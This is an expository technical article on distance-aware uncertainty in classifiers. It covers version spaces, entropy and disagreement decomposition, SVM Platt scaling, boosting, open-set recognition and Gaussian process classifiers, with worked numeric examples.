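# Distance-aware uncertainty in classifiers: how disagreement among discriminants flags unfamiliar inputs

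## Discriminants, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from labelled examples, called the training data. Along with a class, it usually outputs a probability, which people read as its confidence. That confidence can be badly wrong when the input is unlike anything in the training data. For example, a classifier trained to separate cars from bicycles will still label a picture of a horse "car" or "bicycle", sometimes with a probability close to 1. A classifier has distance-aware uncertainty if its uncertainty rises as inputs get further from the training data, so it would be less certain about the horse than about a typical car or bicycle. One popular idea for detecting unfamiliar inputs is to fit many classification rules to the same data and look for inputs on which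 they disagree. Whether disagreement grows with distance depends on the kind of classifier.

Take the simplest case, with two classes. The input x is a list of numbers called features, and the classifier computes from it a single number f(x), the discriminant. A positive value means one class, a negative value means the other, and the points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. To turn the number into a probability, many classifiers apply a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

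p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)))

A discriminant of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a discriminant of 3 gives about 0.95, and a discriminant of −3 gives about 0.05.

Nothing in this formula refers to the training data. Suppose there is one feature, all the training examples lie between −2 and 2, and the fitted discriminant is f(x) = 2x. At x = 2 the probability of the positive class is 0.98. At x = 20, where there are no data, it is within 10^-17 of 1. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, likewise argue that the confidence of ordinary neural networks depends on distance from the decision boundaries, not from the training data.

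### Many discriminants fit the same data

A finite training set rarely singles out one discriminant. Let H be the family of functions that a learning method can choose from, for instance all straight-line boundaries. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define the version space V as the members of H that make no mistake on the training data:

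V = {h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example i}

Here xᵢ is a training input and yᵢ is its label. The setting is idealised because the labels contain no noise and H contains the true rule. Additional examples can shrink V but never enlarge it. The class of a new input is determined only if all members of V assign it the same class; otherwise both classes remain possible.

Whether the hypotheses agree on a query depends on the hypothesis space H as well as on the data. In one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's illustrations, the hypotheses are rectangles, with the positive class inside and the negative class outside. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all rectangles in the version space put one query point in the positive class and another in the negative class, and they disagree only on a third. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, they disagree on all three. In another illustration,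 linear discriminants agree on a query, but adding quadratic ones creates disagreement. The data stay the same in both illustrations, so agreement can come from a narrow hypothesis space rather than plentiful evidence.

Discriminants that all classify the training data correctly can disagree at one distant point and agree at another. Suppose the positive training examples are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The discriminant f(x) = x₁ + a·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two features, classifies all four correctly for every a strictly between −1 and 1. At (0, 10), f equals 10a, so half of these discriminants predict one class and half predict the other. At (10, 0), which is equally far from the training data, f equals 10 for every a, so they all predict the positive class.

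Smoothness explains why plausible discriminants stay close together near the data. A function is k-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most k per unit of distance. If two such functions have the same value at a training input, then at a distance d from that input each has changed by at most kd, so they differ by at most 2kd. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) cites this kind of bound to explain why distance to the training set can stand in for uncertainty. But the bound is only an upper limit, so disagreement can grow with distance but doesn't have to, as the point (10, 0) shows.

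Real labels contain noise, so in practice a discriminant must be allowed some mistakes on the training data. De Mathelin and colleagues give the example of keeping every discriminant with more than 99% training accuracy. Bayesian methods instead weight each discriminant by its posterior probability, which is larger the better the discriminant explains the data. A single-discriminant classifier predicts from one fitted discriminant, while a multi-discriminant classifier averages the predictions of many. *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, by Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, compares both types on road scenes and argues that averaging makes predictions more cautious away from the training data, because the plausible discriminants vary more there.

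### What counts as unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work had not formally defined this notion, and they provided a definition. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Their example is a picture of a car given to an animal classifier.

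That definition covers both inputs from a new class that resembles the known ones, called near-OOD, and inputs that are far from all the training data, called far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use other photographs of objects as the near group. Their far group consists of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, which differ from the training images in both meaning and low-level statistics.

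Benchmarks separate near from far inputs by different criteria, none of which measures distance. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) counts a new class as near if it shares a broader category with a known class. In *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differ from the training data only in meaning, while far sets also differ visibly in style. For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found it too hard to separate near from far by meaning. They instead grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so far inputs on ImageNet are easier to detect by definition.

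*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes unfamiliar inputs that are even closer to the training data. These "adjacent" OOD inputs overlap with it as much as possible, such as a familiar face with a new expression. Conversely, a blurred photograph of a dog may have unusual pixels, but Zhang and colleagues count it as in-distribution because "dog" is still the correct label. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that building any OOD test set requires subjective choices, although entirely new classes leave less room for dispute.

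### Distance awareness and its metric

Liu and colleagues derive distance awareness from a worst-case argument. The training data contain no information about the correct labels outside the region they cover. If those labels are as unfavourable to the classifier as possible, the best prediction there gives every class the same probability. Inside the region, the best prediction is the one the classifier has learned. The optimal rule mixes these two predictions according to the probability that an input x lies inside the region, so a classifier that follows it needs to estimate how far x is from the data.

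The argument is deliberately pessimistic, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that giving every class equal probability can be too cautious for near-OOD inputs. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier isn't trained on pickup trucks, but "truck" is still a sensible label for one.

The formal definition from 2020 goes as follows. A predictive distribution is distance-aware if some summary of it, u(x), that measures the model's uncertainty satisfies

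u(x) = v(d(x, X_IND))

where v is a monotonic function, X_IND is the training domain, and d is the average squared distance from x to the inputs in that domain. The summary might be an entropy or a variance.

In the example, (0, 10) and (10, 0) both have an average squared distance of 102 from the four training points, so a distance-aware classifier would be equally uncertain about them. Averaging over the lines gives a probability of 0.5 at (0, 10) and nearly 1 at (10, 0), so this classifier is not distance-aware in ordinary Euclidean distance. Averaging over many discriminants therefore does not guarantee that a classifier becomes less certain with distance.

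Taken literally, the definition can also count an empty region as closer to the training data than a point within the data. Suppose half of the training data sits at −10 on a line and half at 10. The average squared distance to the data is 100 from the empty midpoint and 200 from the point at 10, so the midpoint counts as closer. The 2022 version of the definition uses a general metric without the square, and with plain distance the two points tie. Liu and colleagues' classic example of distance awareness is a Gaussian process (a model that averages over infinitely many functions) with a similarity measure that decreases with distance. Its uncertainty depends on nearby training examples rather than an average over all of them, which is surely closer to the intended meaning. It seems best to read "distance-aware" a little loosely, as meaning that uncertainty rises with distance from the training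 data in a stated metric.

Distance awareness depends heavily on the chosen metric. "I can come" and "I can't come" differ by two characters but mean opposite things, so for sentences Liu and colleagues want a metric that reflects meaning rather than one that counts edits. For inputs with many dimensions, de Mathelin and colleagues consider Euclidean distance between raw inputs generally irrelevant, and describe finding a relevant distance as the main challenge for methods of this type. The usual alternative is to measure distance in a feature space that a neural network has learned, but this depends on the network keeping different inputs apart.

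A poorly chosen distance measure can be useless. *ShiftGuard* (2026) measured how far an image's features lay from the average features of each class, and found that this distance did not help detect classification errors when the classifier's confidence was already available. The rank correlation between the distance and the confidence scores was only about 0.39, so the distance did not simply duplicate confidence. One of the paper's several untested explanations is that the part of the distance not reflected in confidence was mostly noise. The paper limits the result to this simple distance, and another measure, such as nearest-neighbour distance, might do better.

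### From entropy to disagreement

A classifier can be unsure of an answer for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlap or noise in the classes, as with the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure as they would be about a coin toss, but they could find the answer in a dictionary.

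The boundary between the two depends on the setup. Two classes that overlap on one feature can become separable when a second is added, in which case the apparent noise was due to missing information. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data. De Mathelin and colleagues add that where the data come from matters as well as how much there is. Discriminants that agree in the training region may still differ outside it, so even infinitely many examples from that region can leave the answers elsewhere undetermined, and only examples from the new region would help.

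To measure uncertainty one needs a single number per prediction. Grimmett and colleagues use normalised entropy, which for c classes with probabilities p₁, …, p_c is

H_N = −Σ pᵢ log_c pᵢ

Normalised entropy equals 0 when one class has probability 1, and 1 when all the classes are equally probable. With two classes, the logarithm has base 2, so normalised entropy is the same as ordinary entropy in bits. It is 1 when one class has a probability of 0.5, about 0.29 at 0.95 and about 0.08 at 0.99.

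Entropy alone can't separate ignorance from noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with a coin. Someone certain that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2. Someone who considers every possible bias equally likely averages over them and also gets 1/2. Both predictions have an entropy of 1 bit, although only the first person knows the coin's bias.

To recover it, one has to look at the individual discriminants before averaging. Call them members. Gillis and Trappenberg give the standard decomposition:

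entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members stands for the aleatoric part, and the mutual information, which measures how much the prediction depends on which member one picks, stands for the epistemic part. Mutual information is zero if all the members give the same probabilities and can never be negative, since averaging different distributions only flattens them. It is also the usual measure of disagreement. Four members and two classes are enough to see it work:

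| Members' probabilities for the positive class | Total entropy (bits) | Members' average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the top two rows the averaged probability is 0.5, so the total entropy is the same. In the top row every member gives a probability near 0.5, as expected where the classes overlap. In the middle row the members are confident but contradict each other, which suggests that the data don't determine the class.

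The bottom row could describe either an ordinary input or one far from all the data where the members happen to confidently agree. Neither total entropy nor disagreement would tell the two apart. For instance, four of the lines from the earlier example have a equal to −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. After the sigmoid, their disagreement is about 0.86 bits at (0, 10) and exactly 0 at (10, 0). Liu and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that an ensemble of neural networks is also highly confident far from the data if all its members are.

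### Testing a warning signal

Accuracy on familiar data, the usual measure of a classifier, can't test how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Two classifiers that agree on every test example have the same accuracy, even if they give opposite predictions everywhere else. Grimmett and colleagues make a similar point about precision and recall, which account for false alarms and missed detections but don't measure how confident the classifier was.

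Calibration concerns confidence directly, but it is also an average over the test data. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Liu and colleagues point out that a predictor can ignore its input and still be perfectly calibrated. If half of all examples belong to each class, always outputting 0.5 achieves this, although the predictor's uncertainty is then the same for every input.

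Scoring the predicted probabilities on held-out examples from the training region doesn't help either. De Mathelin and colleagues compared four methods on a toy regression problem, where the task is to predict a number rather than a class. The methods had almost the same uncertainty inside the training region, and so similar validation scores, but very different uncertainty outside it. Validation scores alone therefore give no guidance on which settings work well for OOD inputs.

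A proper test of an uncertainty score needs out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which should score higher than familiar ones. The results are usually summarized by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.9. The OOD input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A useless score gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but a deployed system needs one, and AUROC doesn't determine where to set it.

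The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector that uses a model trained on both images and text. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it reports an AUROC of 100% when the unfamiliar inputs are handwritten digits (far-OOD), but 91.81% when they are similar photographs from CIFAR-100 (near-OOD).

Far inputs aren't always easier to detect, however. *AOE* (2026) includes results for a baseline that uses only the largest predicted probability as its confidence score. When trained on CIFAR-10, the baseline does better on far-OOD inputs (90.73%) than on near-OOD inputs (88.03%), but when trained on CIFAR-100, it does worse on far-OOD inputs (77.76%) than on near-OOD inputs (80.27%). To a person, a digit looks further from a photograph of a bottle than a photograph of a truck does, but the baseline's score doesn't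 measure that distance.

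## Confidence from a single discriminant: support vector machines and boosting

When many discriminants fit the same training data, a support vector machine (SVM) keeps just one of them. Training picks the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the largest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on either side. If the classes overlap, some examples may lie inside the margin or on the wrong side, at a cost that the user sets. The resulting discriminant, as Grimmett and colleagues write it, is

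f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + w₀

The sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ, whose labels yᵢ are +1 or −1. The kernel k measures how similar x is to xᵢ. The learned weights αᵢ are zero except for the support vectors, the training examples that lie on the margin or violate it. The bias w₀ shifts f by the same amount for every x.

Two kernels are especially common. The linear kernel multiplies two inputs feature by feature and adds up the products, so the boundary is a straight line or a plane. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−γ·d²), where d is the distance between the two inputs. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ.

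### From a discriminant to a probability

The SVM's output f is not a probability. Platt (1999) therefore trained the SVM first and then fitted a sigmoid to its outputs, a method known as Platt scaling:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f(x) + B))

A is normally negative, so a larger f means a higher probability of the positive class. One could instead train a kernel classifier to output probabilities directly, but Platt notes that this loses the SVM's sparseness (most of an SVM's weights are zero).

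Users normally fit A and B on held-out examples, because SVM training pushes the values of f on its own examples away from 0. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, the fit uses targets of (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for the positives and 1/(N₋ + 2) for the negatives, instead of 1 and 0. *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, describes the fit in detail and corrects an error in Platt's published pseudocode. It also proves that the fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

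The softened targets don't prevent extreme probabilities. Suppose there are 98 held-out examples of each class, with f = 1 for every positive and f = −1 for every negative. The targets are 0.99 and 0.01, and the best fit, with A about −4.6 and B = 0, matches them exactly. But at f = 2, the same sigmoid gives a probability of 0.9999.

A more basic limitation is that the probability depends on x only through f(x), which for a linear SVM is proportional to the distance from the boundary, and not on how tightly the data constrain that boundary. Take the four training points from the previous section, with positives at (1, ±1) and negatives at (−1, ±1). The widest-margin discriminant is f(x) = x₁. With A = −2 and B = 0, the SVM gives the point (3, 10) a probability of 0.998. But of all the discriminants x₁ + a·x₂ that separate the two classes, only 65% put (3, 10) in the positive class.

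If we add positives at (1, 10) and (1, −10) and negatives at (−1, 10) and (−1, −10), only lines with a between −0.1 and 0.1 still fit. They all put (3, 10) in the positive class. The training example nearest to (3, 10) is now 2 units away instead of about 9. But the SVM's discriminant is still x₁, so with the same A and B it still gives (3, 10) a probability of 0.998.

### Far from the training data

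With A = −2 and B = 0, a discriminant of 1 gives a probability of 0.88, and 5 gives 0.99995. With a linear kernel, f changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so its size grows without limit in every direction except those parallel to the boundary. In most directions, a linear SVM therefore becomes more certain as inputs move away from the data.

An RBF SVM behaves differently because its kernel shrinks quickly with distance. With γ = 1, the kernel is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. A few units away from all the support vectors, every term in the sum is nearly zero, so f is approximately w₀. The probability is then 0.65 if w₀ is 0.3 and 0.95 if w₀ is 1.5, whether the input is 10 units from the data or 10,000.

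An RBF SVM's confidence far from the data therefore depends on the bias w₀ and not on the distance. It isn't always extreme, but it can be higher than near the data. Suppose w₀ = 1.5 and f = −1 at a familiar negative example, where the SVM predicts the negative class with a probability of 0.88. As the input moves far from the data, f must rise to about 1.5, passing through 0 on the way. The SVM first becomes less certain, then switches class, and finally predicts the positive class with a probability of 0.95.

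Kwok (1999), in *Moderating the Outputs of Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, tested an SVM on a toy problem with 500 training points from five clusters. He used a polynomial kernel, which, like a linear kernel, doesn't shrink to zero with distance. A fitted sigmoid gave high confidence over most of the input space, including regions with very little data.

Kwok then replaced the single value f(x) with a bell curve centred on it. Its width reflects how loosely the data determine the SVM's weights. He averaged the class probability over this curve to get what he calls the moderated output. In the toy problem, this output became less certain away from the data. It crosses 0.5 at the same boundary as before, so the predicted class stays the same in a two-class problem.

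Kwok also tried the method on Reuters news stories. The average variance of the bell curve was smaller for topics with more training documents, so it reflects information about the data that Platt scaling leaves out. But for most topics the variance was too small to matter, and the point where precision equals recall, averaged over topics, was 72.0% with or without moderation.

### Boosting

LogitBoost, a popular boosting method, adds up the outputs of many small classifiers, usually decision trees:

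f(x) = Σ wᵢ hᵢ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the output of the i-th tree and wᵢ is its weight. Grimmett and colleagues use 500 learners but combine them into a single discriminant, f. The probability is exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(−f)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(f) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2f)), which is Platt's sigmoid with A = −2 and B = 0.

LogitBoost is nevertheless a single-discriminant classifier. Training fits its trees in sequence, and each new tree concentrates on what the earlier ones got wrong, so the trees aren't alternative answers to the same question. Suppose two trees contribute 0.8 and 0.7 at one input, and 2.5 and −1 at another. Both pairs sum to 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.95. The spread is much larger at the second input, but LogitBoost never uses it. The spread also wouldn't be a good measure of disagreement, since the −1 may just correct an overshoot by the first tree.

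In a boosted tree model, each tree compares features with thresholds that lie within the range of the training values. Once a feature passes its last threshold, increasing it further changes no tree's output, so f stays constant. A model that gives a probability of 0.98 at the edge of the data will still give 0.98 a thousand times further out along that feature. Grimmett and colleagues expected LogitBoost to have the same problems as the SVM because it also learns a single decision boundary.

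Measuring disagreement in boosting requires several complete boosted models. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) tested such ensembles with gradient boosting, a related method. Disagreement among the models detected out-of-distribution inputs far better than total uncertainty did, but the ensembles had little advantage at detecting ordinary errors. On continuous synthetic data, small irregularities in the decision boundaries made epistemic uncertainty harder to distinguish from aleatoric uncertainty.

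Training several models multiplies the computation required, so the same paper also derives a "virtual" ensemble from a single boosted model, which gave useful estimates on classification tasks with categorical features. One of the two kinds of ensemble trains its models to approximate samples from a posterior distribution. *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022) notes that this kind has better theoretical properties but that the two perform very similarly in practice.

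### Recalibration and rejection

Refitting A and B can correct a single discriminant's average confidence on familiar data, and Grimmett and colleagues cite earlier work in which SVMs performed well after calibration. But the same A and B apply to every input. In the four-point example, the SVM gives the distant point (10, 0) a probability of nearly 1. Lowering this to 0.88 requires A = −0.2, which gives the positive training examples a probability of only 0.55.

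Including unfamiliar examples in the calibration set wouldn't solve the problem either. A sigmoid only rises or only falls as f increases, so it can't give 0.12 at f = −1, 0.88 at f = 1 and 0.5 at f = 10.

A classifier can also reject an input when neither class reaches some minimum probability, such as 0.9. With A = −2 and B = 0, this rejects inputs for which f lies between about −1.1 and 1.1. The rule is useful for ambiguous inputs near the boundary, but the four-point SVM would reject all of its own training examples, which have a class probability of 0.88, and accept (10, 0). For an RBF SVM, the result far from the data depends on the bias w₀. The threshold rejects every distant input if w₀ is 0.3 and accepts every one if w₀ is 1.5.

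Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues note in *Toward Open Set Recognition* that this kind of rejection was designed for uncertain inputs, not for inputs from outside the known classes. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* also states that "uncertain is not unknown", and that an unknown input need not look uncertain to the classifier.

### Limiting the accepted region

Open-set recognition is the task of assigning inputs to known classes while labelling everything else "unknown". Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an SVM that separates dogs from birds and frogs. The "dog" side of the boundary extends forever, so a raccoon that falls on that side is a "dog" no matter how far it is from any dog in the training data. They define open space as the region far from the known data, and open space risk as

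R = (accepted volume in open space) / (total accepted volume)

The volumes are measured inside a large ball of radius R₀ that contains the training data and the open space. If the data occupy a smaller ball of radius r, the risk for a linear SVM is about 1 − (r/R₀)^d, where d is the number of features. If R₀ is ten times r, the risk is 0.99 with two features and within 10^-10 of 1 with ten, so nearly all of the region that a linear SVM accepts lies in open space.

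Their solution, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the boundary and accepts only inputs in the slab between them. It moves both planes to balance open space risk against errors on the training data. As the outer ball grows, the slab's share of its volume approaches zero. But *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that the slab is still infinite. In the four-point example, a slab between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2 excludes (10, 0) but includes (1, 1000).

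A one-class SVM can enclose the accepted region. It is trained on examples of a single class and accepts an input when Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) exceeds a threshold. With an RBF kernel and a positive threshold, it rejects every sufficiently distant input because the sum goes to zero. With a linear kernel, the accepted region is still half of the space. To handle several classes, one can train a one-class SVM for each and call an input unknown if none accepts it. Scheirer and colleagues report that these models are sensitive to the choice of kernel and parameters, and that with RBF kernels they often fit the training examples too tightly. A region that is too tight also rejects new examples of the known class.

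An ordinary RBF SVM can also have a bounded accepted region while still learning from the other classes. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) proved in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* that the region classified as positive is bounded if and only if the bias w₀ is negative, because f tends to w₀ far from the data. In a two-class problem, the sign of the bias only determines which class distant inputs are assigned to. But with one SVM per class, each trained against all the other classes, a distant input that every SVM classifies as negative can be labelled unknown.

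Mendes Júnior and colleagues found that most SVMs trained this way already had a negative bias, compared with only about half of those trained on pairs of classes. Their informal explanation is that examples from the other classes tend to surround the positive ones. In a synthetic data set where one class formed a ring around the other two, the SVM for the ring had a positive bias, so it assigned all distant points to the ring class.

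To avoid such cases, they add a term λw₀ to the quantity that the SVM minimises. This penalises a positive bias, and a large enough λ makes the bias negative. They tested the modified SVM on around twenty data sets, training on 3, 6, 9 or 12 classes and holding out the rest as unknowns. It ranked first on most measures, with two other open-set methods close behind.

In two of the image sets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, the unknown classes were probably easier to separate than truly new ones would be, because the features came from neural networks trained on all ten classes, including those that later served as unknowns. The method also requires a kernel that vanishes with distance, and there is no proof that a λ chosen on part of the training data will keep the bias negative on all of it. If the bias is not negative, one would have to retrain with a larger λ, although this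 never happened in the reported experiments.

These methods give a yes-or-no answer about whether an input is too far away, whereas the Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM) gives a graded one. It combines a binary SVM with a one-class model based on "compact abating probability". *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) explains that this means the probability of belonging to a class decreases as an input moves from the known data into open space. This is a form of distance awareness that doesn't require averaging over many plausible discriminants.

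However, limiting the accepted region doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs that fall inside it. If a pickup truck has nearly the same features as the trucks in the training data, a one-class SVM for trucks will accept it, and W-SVM is unlikely to lower its probability.

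## Gaussian process classifiers: averaging over all plausible discriminants

A Gaussian process classifier averages the predictions of infinitely many discriminants, giving more weight to those that explain the training labels better. Kwok's moderated SVM output, described above, also averages over a bell curve, but it fits a single SVM first, whereas a Gaussian process classifier includes the averaging in the model itself. Whether a Gaussian process classifier also becomes less certain farther from the training data depends mostly on its kernel.

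### From prior to posterior

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite list of inputs jointly follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which extends the bell curve to several variables. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, call the discriminant f a latent function because the training data contain only labels, never values of f.

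The starting distribution, or prior, has a mean, usually 0 everywhere, and a kernel. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), so it states how closely the two values go together. The RBF kernel from the previous section becomes

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−d² / (2ℓ²))

where d is the distance between the inputs. The output variance σ² sets how far f typically strays from 0. The length scale ℓ sets how far one has to move before f changes much.

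Suppose σ² = 4 and ℓ = 1. Before any data arrive, f has a standard deviation of 2 at every input, so about 95% of the discriminants give a value between −4 and 4 at any given input, or a probability between 0.02 and 0.98. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average probability is 0.5. The values of f at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 if the inputs are 1 unit apart, and 0.01 if they are 3 units apart.

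Each training example, at xᵢ with label yᵢ = +1 or −1, then multiplies the weight of every discriminant f by sigmoid(yᵢ·f(xᵢ)). For a positive example, this factor is 0.88 if f(xᵢ) = 2 and 0.12 if f(xᵢ) = −2. Applying the factors from all the examples and rescaling the weights gives the posterior.

A bell curve multiplied by sigmoids is no longer a bell curve, so the posterior has no simple formula. The usual remedy is to approximate it with a Gaussian that has mean μ and covariance matrix A at the training inputs. The value of f at a new input x then also follows a bell curve, with mean m and variance v:

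m = kₓᵀ K⁻¹ μ

v = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K⁻¹ − K⁻¹AK⁻¹) kₓ

K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and kₓ is the list of kernel values between x and each training input. The mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, like an SVM's discriminant without the bias term. The variance, which has no counterpart in an SVM, equals the prior variance at x minus the reduction due to the training data.

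### Averaging the sigmoid

The class probability is the average of sigmoid(f) over the bell curve with mean m and variance v. This average has no exact formula, but it does if we replace the sigmoid with a similar function, Φ(z), which is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) is below z. *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) uses Φ(f) as the class probability. The average of Φ(f) over the bell curve with mean m and variance v is exactly Φ(m / √(1 + v)).

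To carry this over to the sigmoid, one can stretch Φ until the two curves have the same slope at 0, which is 1/4. The function Φ(f·√(π/8)) has that slope and stays close to the sigmoid elsewhere. Applying the exact formula to it, and then changing back, gives

p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

A larger variance shrinks the number inside the sigmoid and moves the probability towards 0.5, but never past it, as with Kwok's moderated output.

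For an input close to the training data, with m = 3 and v = 0.5, the denominator is about 1.09 and the probability is 0.94, compared with 0.95 without the variance. For a more distant input, with m = 0.3 and v = 4, the denominator is about 1.60 and the probability is 0.55.

The smallest possible training set shows where such values come from. Keep σ² = 4 and ℓ = 1, and suppose there is one positive example. At the example itself, the posterior of f has a mean of 1.21 and a variance of 2.53. The formulas then give:

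| Distance from the example | Mean m | Variance v | Probability of the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 | 2.53 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.46 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 3.97 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 4.00 | 0.50 |

One example is weak evidence, so the classifier is only 70% confident even at the example itself. By a distance of 4, the example has almost no influence.

### Laplace's method and expectation propagation

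The Gaussian approximation to the posterior can distort the confidence. Williams and Barber's *Bayesian Classification with Gaussian Processes* uses Laplace's method, which centers the Gaussian on the posterior's peak and sets its width from the curvature there. This is fast, but the posterior is lopsided because labels rule out values of f with the wrong sign and barely affect large values with the right sign. The peak is therefore much closer to 0 than the average is.

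Kuss and Rasmussen illustrate this with a single latent value that has a prior standard deviation of 5 and a positive label. The posterior peaks at about 1.9, but its mean is about 3.9. The exact averaged probability of the positive class at that input is 0.91, while Laplace's method gives 0.77.

Expectation propagation (EP) aims for the posterior's mean and variance instead of its peak. It replaces the factor contributed by each training label with an adjustable Gaussian. It then goes through the examples one at a time:

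1. Remove the example's Gaussian factor from the current approximation.
2. Put the example's true factor in its place and compute the resulting mean and variance.
3. Adjust the Gaussian factor so that the approximation has the same mean and variance.

The procedure repeats until nothing changes. Kuss and Rasmussen couldn't prove that it always converges for this model, but they had never seen it fail to. In their single-label illustration, EP gives a probability of 0.88, much closer to the exact 0.91.

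The gap between EP and Laplace's method persists with many training examples. The posterior is then roughly a high-dimensional bell curve with the wrong-signed regions cut off, and most of its mass lies far from its peak. Kuss and Rasmussen simulated a bell curve in 767 dimensions, cut off so that every coordinate was positive. The peak stayed at 0 while the mass moved away from it, and the distribution of a single coordinate was very close to an ordinary bell curve. EP can therefore fit the distribution well, while Laplace's method would be centred on the peak, away from most of the mass.

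In a toy problem with two training points, Nickisch and Rasmussen measured how far several Gaussian approximations were from the exact posterior, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The divergence was 0.118 for EP, the same to three decimals as for the best possible Gaussian, and 0.557 for Laplace's method. They recommend EP in almost all cases unless computing time is very limited.

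Far from the data, both methods return the prior, at least with an RBF kernel. Near the data, Laplace makes the classifier less confident than the evidence justifies. This makes the classifier look careful, but it also narrows the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Far from the data with an RBF kernel

With an RBF kernel, every entry of kₓ goes to 0 as x moves away from all the training inputs. The formulas then give m = 0 and v = σ², and the probability goes to 0.5. The mean alone would give the same probability without averaging, because sigmoid(0) is 0.5 whatever the variance. An RBF SVM with bias w₀ = 0 also gives 0.5 far from the training inputs, using a single discriminant.

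In the example with m = 0.3 and v = 4, putting only the mean into the sigmoid gives 0.57, and averaging lowers it to 0.55. The probability is close to 0.5 mostly because the mean is small. Averaging matters more where the mean is still large but the variance has grown. With m = 3 and v = 4, it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.87.

The return to 0.5 also depends on the prior mean being 0. Kuss and Rasmussen note that a zero mean means assuming both classes are equally probable before seeing any data. If the prior mean were 1.5 everywhere, distant inputs would get a positive-class probability of 0.82 without averaging and 0.72 with averaging at v = 4, so averaging only partly offsets the prior mean.

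The variance contributes something that the mean can't, which is a way to tell ignorance from class overlap. Compare two inputs with m = 0:

| Input | Variance v | Averaged probability | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among many training examples of both classes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Far from all training examples | 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

At the input among the overlapping classes, nearly all the discriminants give a probability between 0.35 and 0.65, so they agree that the two classes are about equally likely. At the distant input, about 27% of them give a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, some favoring one class and some the other. Averaging the predictions hides this difference between the inputs, which is visible in how much the discriminants disagree.

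Nickisch and Rasmussen plot a one-dimensional example in which the uncertainty about f is smallest at the decision boundary, even though the class is most uncertain there. Near the boundary, positive and negative labels constrain f from both sides and keep it close to 0. Deep inside a class, the labels rule out negative values of f but do little to determine whether it is 3 or 6.

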